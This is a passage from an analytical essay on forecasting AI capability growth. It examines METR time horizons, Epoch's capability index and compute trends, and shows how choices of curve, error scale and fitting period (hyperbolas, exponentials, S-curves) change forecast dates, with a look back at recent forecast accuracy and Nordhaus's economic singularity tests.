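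A larger concern is how well either measure carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and software can score most of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

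*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 per cent success, estimated from ECI scores, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Some of this gap may come from converting ECI scores into horizons. An 80 per cent threshold is also hard to meet on real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or badly specified, even a perfect model would miss it at every length. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, so the horizon is probably too optimistic as a forecast of office work.

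### Steady compute, faster progress

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The table combines these rates. Its last two rows use Epoch's rough finding, published when it launched the ECI, that the time horizon doubles with every 5 points.

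| | Non-reasoning models | Since reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 5× | 5× |
| ECI points per year | 6 | 14 |
| ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | 8.6 | 20 |
| Implied doublings of the time horizon per year | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Implied doubling time of the horizon (months) | 10 | 4.3 |

Training compute grew at the same rate throughout, so it can't explain the change of pace. A forecaster who converted compute into ECI points at the old rate in September 2024 would have predicted a gain of 13 points by November 2026, compared with about 30 at the actual rate. That 17-point shortfall is equivalent to underestimating the time horizon by a factor of 11.

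This doesn't show that compute stopped mattering, because the training totals leave out much of the reinforcement learning and all the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer. Both could have grown far faster than fivefold a year, since they started from almost nothing.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, argues that growth in the time horizon must slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, and expects this in 2026 or 2027. The horizon was growing about tenfold a year when the post appeared, and METR's November figures imply the same rate, so growth had not yet slowed.

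Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same break in four measures. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before. Scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, didn't speed up. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real break.

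The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Lewis suggests that the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may be an artefact of how people choose tests. Agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they cover similar skills. Even if the acceleration is real, these data can't separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer, because developers started using all three within a few months of one another.

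AI systems that do AI research may be changing the relationship again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, judging by the company's own version of the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup came from automated research.

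Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling would require. Treat capability as effective compute, and suppose that on a logarithmic scale training compute adds c a year and better methods add a. To double the total with no faster growth in compute, methods must improve m times as fast as before, where

c + ma = 2(c + a), so m = 2 + c/a

If the two had contributed equally, methods would now be improving three times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3. A forecast based on compute alone would miss this speedup. Epoch's public index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no second acceleration, but it covers many companies and depends on which models they release.

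### Regressing ability on compute

The same growth in compute produces different curves on different measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) classifies these curves. For each tenfold increase in compute, an index like the ECI rises by a fixed number of points, and a time horizon is multiplied by a fixed factor. A percentage score follows an S-curve and flattens near 100.

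The choice of measure can therefore determine the conclusion before anyone looks at the data. Suppose one developer keeps spending more on training while another keeps its budget fixed and benefits only from cheaper chips and better methods. The second developer eventually catches up on any test with a maximum score, but the gap between their time horizons keeps growing.

For percentage scores, Fogelson and colleagues derive a simple formula by assuming that an answer is correct only if every token in it is, and that errors are independent:

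accuracy = exp(−A·T·C^(−α))

C is effective training compute, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and A and α are constants. If α has the value from DeepMind's 2022 experiments, halving a small error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Compute growing fivefold a year would increase that much in 2.8 years.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show how badly the formula can fail as a forecast. The best score rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026, about nine months later. By the formula, that gain needs about 40 million times as much compute, which would take 11 years at fivefold annual growth, or four and a half years if better methods added a tenfold gain each year.

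Within a family of similar models, compute predicts ability well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used models of different sizes from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They had 30 data points, spread over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They fitted

log(time horizon) = constant + β × log(training compute)

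with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, but one β for all of them. This single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation left after the constants. Adjusting for models whose size and training data were out of balance raised the figure to 95 per cent.

The fit has limited use in forecasting. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmark scores and measured only the Llama models directly, less carefully than METR usually does. They also report only how well the line fits the data that produced it, with no error for models left out of the fit. More importantly, the constants absorb differences in training methods, which a forecaster would have to predict for future models. Larger regressions are difficult because the leading companies rarely disclose their training compute.

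*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, allows a rough estimate of compute's share of progress. With its coefficient of 0.168, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 units of ability a year. Better methods added 0.30, so compute accounts for nearly half. The paper also compared models with similar training compute directly and found a median gain from methods of about 0.4 units a year, which lowers compute's share to 40 per cent.

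### The case for each kind of measure

Epoch AI still regards scale as the main driver of AI progress. Compute also has advantages as a predictor, because it is hard to inflate and forecasters can anticipate some of its growth from chip orders and data-centre construction.

Forecasters can also use compute to anticipate a slowdown that they would miss by extrapolating a capability trend. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years.

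Both of those dates look too late. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The warning could still be right about what happens after that, unless AI researchers become productive enough to make up for scarce compute, which the model rules out by assumption.

A developer's total compute might predict capabilities better than the compute for its final training runs, since the total includes reinforcement learning and experiments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates this total for the largest US developers. The estimates are often very uncertain and include chips that serve customers.

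Direct measures of ability don't have to be converted from compute, and they showed the change of pace in 2024, which the training compute totals didn't. But neither measure has a comparable record from before 2019, and their tests keep changing. The tasks that challenge today's models, for example, weren't in METR's original set.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, made some of the least accurate forecasts.

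| Quantity | Forecast | Result | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | at least 12 months |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | at least 12 months |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 | 8 months |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least 5 months |
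| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | – |

The rows come from different forecasters. Todd was more optimistic than most about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast for them was even further off. Todd's forecast of a 6-hour time horizon still looked on track in October.

Percentage scores seem to have been the hardest to predict, partly because people misjudge S-curves. Todd admits to not having fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large an advance as one from 10 to 20. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), roughly double in both cases, whereas a rise from 10 to 12 per cent increases them by only 23 per cent. When scores on a benchmark rise steeply, a forecast that expects an ability a year too late can miss the score by 60 percentage points.

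But benchmark results can sometimes be predicted. In a survey about progress during 2025, which Epoch AI later scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Todd's forecast for a year later was 8 points lower than that median. The survey's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low.

Revenue forecasts were closer, but revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt the products. Todd, whose FrontierMath forecast was far too low, forecast $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks that may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

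Todd attributes the errors mainly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led Todd to make many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Data on training compute wouldn't have settled the question, because compute had grown at the same rate before and after progress sped up.

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI agents had found. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, expecting a wider gap between AI's performance on problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and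 on original research. Benchmark scores were a better guide to real achievements in mathematics than Todd had assumed. In Naam's comparison, however, they greatly overstated what AI could do in everyday work at OpenAI and Google.

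## How the fitted curve depends on the quantity and the method

Forecasters can get very different dates from the same quantity, depending on which curve they fit, the scale on which they measure its errors and the period they fit it to. In several well-known attempts to find the shape of AI progress, these choices affected the result at least as much as the data did.

### A hyperbola and an exponential on different scales

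Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, Valentin2026 used METR's time horizons to look for growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted the curve

H = A/(T − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, T is the date at which it becomes infinite and A is a constant. Valentin2026 set the exponent q by hand and let the software find A and T. The date depended heavily on q:

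| q | Date of infinity | Time from a one-month horizon to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

Higher exponents fitted the data better and gave later dates. Valentin2026 nevertheless ruled out exponents above 3, because critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and because it assumed that a model able to do month-long tasks would be at most a few months from doing tasks of any length. The forecast of a singularity by November 2026 therefore depended as much on these two assumptions as on METR's measurements. All three dates that Valentin2026 allowed have now passed, and the longest time horizon is about a working week.

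The case for a hyperbola rested on its squared error, which was several times smaller than the exponential's. A reader called gjm checked the code and found that Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. On the raw scale, a 10 per cent error in GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes counts about 1,200 times as much as a 10 per cent error in GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes, because the errors are squared. On a logarithmic scale the two count equally. The exponential had therefore given up accuracy on the newest models to fit the old ones, and the comparison then penalised it for missing the newest. gjm fitted both curves both ways:

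| Curve | Fitted to | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola (q = 2) | raw values | 0.2088 |
| Exponential | logarithms | 1.2915 |
| Exponential | raw values | 0.1067 |
| Hyperbola | logarithms | about 6.9 |

The exponential fit better whenever both curves were treated the same way. Valentin2026 checked the code, replied "you are completely right" and put a correction at the top of the post.

The logarithmic scale suits these data better because the errors grow in proportion to the horizon. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction. A four-minute horizon could therefore be about two to eight minutes, and a 40-hour horizon about 20 to 80 hours.

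gjm's refitted exponential doubles every 4.5 months. Extended to METR's update of 20 November 2026, it gives a time horizon of 24 hours. Adding the 55 per cent by which METR's January change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon gives 37 hours, close to the working week that METR's latest results imply. The match may be partly luck, since METR changed its tasks again for the November update. The hyperbola with q = 3 had already been infinite for five days.

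Measuring the same models differently can favour a different curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with METR's human testers instead of with a fixed success rate, because people also fail more often on long tasks. It finds more support for a curve with a finite end date under this measure than under METR's.

That could follow from the definition. Suppose the measure is the task length t at which a model's success rate falls to the human rate. Suppose also that for both the model and the testers, ln(p/(1 − p)) falls in a straight line as log t rises, as in METR's method. The two lines cross at

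log t = (a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂)

where a₁ and b₁ are the model's intercept and slope, and a₂ and b₂ are the testers'. If newer models have slopes closer and closer to the human one, the denominator reaches zero on a finite date and the horizon becomes infinite, even if every model is only slightly better than the last. Infinity here means that the model does at least as well as the testers on long tasks, however long. It doesn't require any explosion in the rate of progress.

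### One date from five series

Cam Pedersen's half-joking post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted five unrelated series at once with the curve

y = k/(T − t) + c

All five series shared the same end date, T, but each had its own k and c, because quantities such as benchmark scores and tokens per dollar are measured in different units.

Pedersen found that choosing the T with the smallest total error always selected the latest date in the search, because a hyperbola far from its end date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the series best. A search up to 2050 would therefore have given 2050 as the date of the singularity.

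Pedersen therefore took each series separately and looked for a peak in R², the share of the variation that the curve explains. If a series bends towards a particular date, R² should peak at that date and fall for later ones. Only the count of arXiv papers about "emergent" behaviour had such a peak, so it alone set the date in 2034. Removing it moved the date back to the edge of the search range, and removing any other series didn't change it. The series for the share of code written by an AI assistant had two points, so a curve with k and c free fitted it perfectly for every possible date. After a reader found that three of the benchmark scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

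The test is better than forcing five series to agree, but it can't distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. If a quantity doubles exactly once a year, from 1 to 16 over four years, a straight line explains 87 per cent of its variation. Pedersen's curve explains the most, 99.9 per cent, when T is 1.6 years after the last observation, so the test would indicate a clear singularity in a series that has none. Adding another year of data moves T about ten months later.

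Taking logarithms first would turn that series into a straight line with no peak. Pedersen did this for the number of tokens a dollar buys, because one very cheap model was an outlier, but not for the paper count. The paper count may therefore have been growing exponentially, and the 2034 date may come from not taking its logarithm.

### Eight curves on four measures

In a much more careful comparison from April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and WeirdML.

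| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Line with at most one bend | software chooses whether and where to bend it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The curves' names can mislead because Epoch fits them to the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line in that series means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and an exponential means that it grows double-exponentially. Epoch's hyperbola is also far more explosive than Valentin2026's, whose logarithm is only a constant minus q·ln(T − t). A poor result for Epoch's hyperbola would therefore be little evidence against Valentin2026's conjecture.

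Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then repeated this after adding each later observation in turn. The main measure was the average error on scores within six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch chose in advance. Extra parameters give a curve no automatic advantage in this test, although they always improve its fit to the data used to estimate it.

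Epoch also repeated the test on four versions of each series. One version kept only record-setting models, another kept the main numbered releases of three companies, and two used daily values. In one of the daily versions, it filled the gaps between records with gradual rises, so that more frequent model releases would not look like faster progress. Finally, it dropped observations one at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

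The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures, and a single straight line did best on WeirdML. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the first three measures nearly as well. The test is therefore good evidence that progress on those measures sped up, but not good evidence of whether it sped up once or is still speeding up. The five-year forecasts differ greatly between those two cases.

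The list of curves also limited what Epoch could find, because none of the eight levels off at a ceiling and the five smooth ones can only bend upwards. The reasoning split describes the last change of pace well, but nobody would have thought of it before reasoning models appeared, and it can't be used to predict the next change.

A similar ambiguity affects the evidence that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. METR drew a trend of 29 points a year through recent results on the company's internal version of the ECI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published points and found that they also fit a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the earlier rate was half of 29, the new rate is about 24 points a year, which gives a lower forecast from the same points.

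### Whether an S-curve has already turned

An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out looking exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. They concluded that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth.

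A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for the models released on either side of the inflection date as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). If the curve passed near these points, its ceiling was between three and four hours.

METR had published a higher figure, nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, before the paper appeared. The margin of error was too wide for this result alone to rule out the curve. But Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, and the best models have since reached about ten times the ceiling. METR's changes to its tasks explain only a small part of this gap.

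Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which is about 12 times as large. But they fitted the S-curve to raw values, whereas METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. Valentin2026's post has the same mismatch, though there it led to the opposite forecast. When gjm refitted the exponential to raw values, its error fell to a twelfth, so the mismatch could account for the whole difference. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

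METR avoids S-curves because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra shows why. If E is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached and L is the ceiling, a logistic curve has the height

E/(1 + E/L)

When the exponential E is 1, a curve with a ceiling L of 100 has a height of 0.990, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 has a height of 0.9999. Telling them apart would require data accurate to better than 1 per cent. The curve is half as high as the exponential only when E equals L, at the inflection point. With errors as large as METR's, a single result can hardly reveal a ceiling before the curve is halfway to it.

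*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay replying to the paper, gives other examples of people predicting too early that a trend would level off. For years, official forecasters predicted that annual additions of solar power would soon stop growing, and the United Nations projected that falling birth rates would soon steady. Both trends continued. The essay argues that every exponential ends eventually, but that this is no reason to expect the end now.

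As a default, the essay suggests Lindy's law, that a process nobody understands will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within another s years is

s/(a + s)

The essay's own rule is to count a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. By Epoch's analysis, that was in September 2024, which gives a 47 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years. Dating the trend from 2019 instead makes it seven years old and lowers the chance to 2/9, or 22 per cent. The starting date matters here as much as it does in curve fitting. A change of shape could also mean faster growth.

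Ge and colleagues' second model replaces the single S-curve with a product of two, one for an AI model's base ability and one for the boost from reasoning. They prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can keep growing quickly until the last curve passes its inflection point. Continued exponential growth would then depend on a supply of new breakthroughs. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and the forecast diverged from METR's trend in July 2026.

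This forecast hasn't done well so far. The reasoning factor can at most double after its inflection point. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about six hours for June 2026, so if base ability had nearly stopped improving by then, the plateau would be about 12 hours. Adjusting for METR's change of tasks in January raises that to 19 hours, half the current figure. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found continued exponential gains on tasks that a computer can check. But only five months have passed since the forecasts diverged, and another breakthrough of the kind the model allows for may have followed reasoning.

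### A procedure for fitting

These cases suggest that anyone fitting a curve to AI progress should first choose the quantity, its unit and the period to be fitted, before looking at any curve. The choice of period alone can double a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra extended METR's exponential trend since 2019, which gave a time horizon of a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, and raised this to 24 hours because growth might recently have been faster (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Another exponential, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 and doubling every 4.3 months, the rate found in a reanalysis of more recent models, gives 40 hours, which is about what happened.

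The forecaster should then measure every curve's errors on the same scale, chosen to reflect the kind of errors the measurements contain. For time horizons, that scale is logarithmic. On a raw scale, the newest and largest values dominate the fit, and these are often the least certain. For example, METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted success curve and pushed its midpoint to the right. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to just over 7 hours.

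Errors in these series also aren't independent. Every model takes the same tasks, so if METR overestimates how long the hardest ones take people, the best models' horizons will all be too high. METR thinks this is likely, because the tasks with the longest estimated times are disproportionately ones it overestimated. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of r, a series of n points carries roughly as much information about its average as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent points. If r is 0.5, Ge and colleagues' 15 models are equivalent to about five independent points, and their simple S-curve has three parameters. Nagy and colleagues allowed for such correlations in their study of computing records, but few people who fit curves to AI benchmarks do.

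Testing a curve requires leaving a continuous stretch at the end of the series out of the fit, because a randomly chosen point in the middle is easy to guess from its neighbours. For the same reason, METR tested its success curves on whole families of similar tasks that it had left out of the fit. The simplest version, in which all models share one slope, predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this, but a flexible curve that they fitted to all models together did better still. METR's own flexible curves hadn't helped, probably because METR fitted a separate one to each model.

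Finally, the forecaster should publish the dates from every curve that survives the test. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, does this for four curves that fit about equally well:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
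| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The fastest and slowest of the first three differ by ten months for the nearer milestone and by over two and a half years for the further one. Moss also tried a curve with a finite end date. The data hardly changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start, so any date from that curve would have been the analyst's own guess.

The same problem arises in forecasts that don't mention a singularity. The AI Futures model, a widely used forecast of AI timelines, has a parameter d for how long each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the one before. If the first doubling takes m months and d is below 1, all future doublings together take

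m/(1 − d)

With m at 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if d is 0.92 and after 24 months if d is 0.85. If d is 1, every doubling takes equally long and the horizon never becomes infinite. Valentin2026's curve is the same curve with d = 2^(−1/q), so capping q at 3 assumes that each doubling takes at most 79 per cent as long as the last. Changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045. Yet the total time for the first five doublings differs by only 15 per cent between those two values of d, which is hard to detect when each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two.

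Publishing the date at which the curves separate is also useful. Ge and colleagues did so, which makes their forecast easy to check even though their comparison of errors was flawed.

### Testing the economy instead

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus works out what else should be happening in an economy where computers are about to cause runaway growth, then checks the statistics for those signs.

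Nordhaus's model depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, capital can replace workers easily enough that capital's share of income keeps rising as it becomes more productive. *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which labour stays constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

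With an elasticity of σ, capital's share s of income follows

s/(1 − s) = c × (effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where c is a constant and effective capital is the amount of capital times its productivity. At 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital must grow about a thousandfold for capital's share to rise from a third to two-thirds. If the amount of capital grows 3 per cent a year and its productivity 10 per cent, that takes about 55 years. When labour is constant, output grows at roughly s times the rate of effective capital, so economic growth would double over the same period, from about 4 to 9 per cent a year. With an elasticity below 1, the exponent is negative, capital's share falls and growth slows down.

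Nordhaus derived six such predictions about the direction of economic trends, and four were wrong. Productivity growth, for example, should have been accelerating but was slowing. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

This approach has an advantage over fitting a single curve because the six predictions come from one model, which stops a forecaster from keeping only whichever series happens to bend upwards. A mistaken model can also fail several tests at once, whereas a hyperbola with a free end date can fit almost any rising series.

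But the tests respond slowly. Statistics up to 2017 could not reflect the effects of systems built later, and new technology takes time to spread through an economy. The forecast for 2100 also depends on effective capital growing at about 13 per cent a year. If effective capital tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, a thousandfold increase would take just over six years. AI chips are still a small part of all capital, so their stock could keep tripling for some time before capital's share of national income moved much. Nordhaus's tests are therefore better for judging whether AI has started to transform the economy than for predicting when AI systems will reach a particular level of ability.
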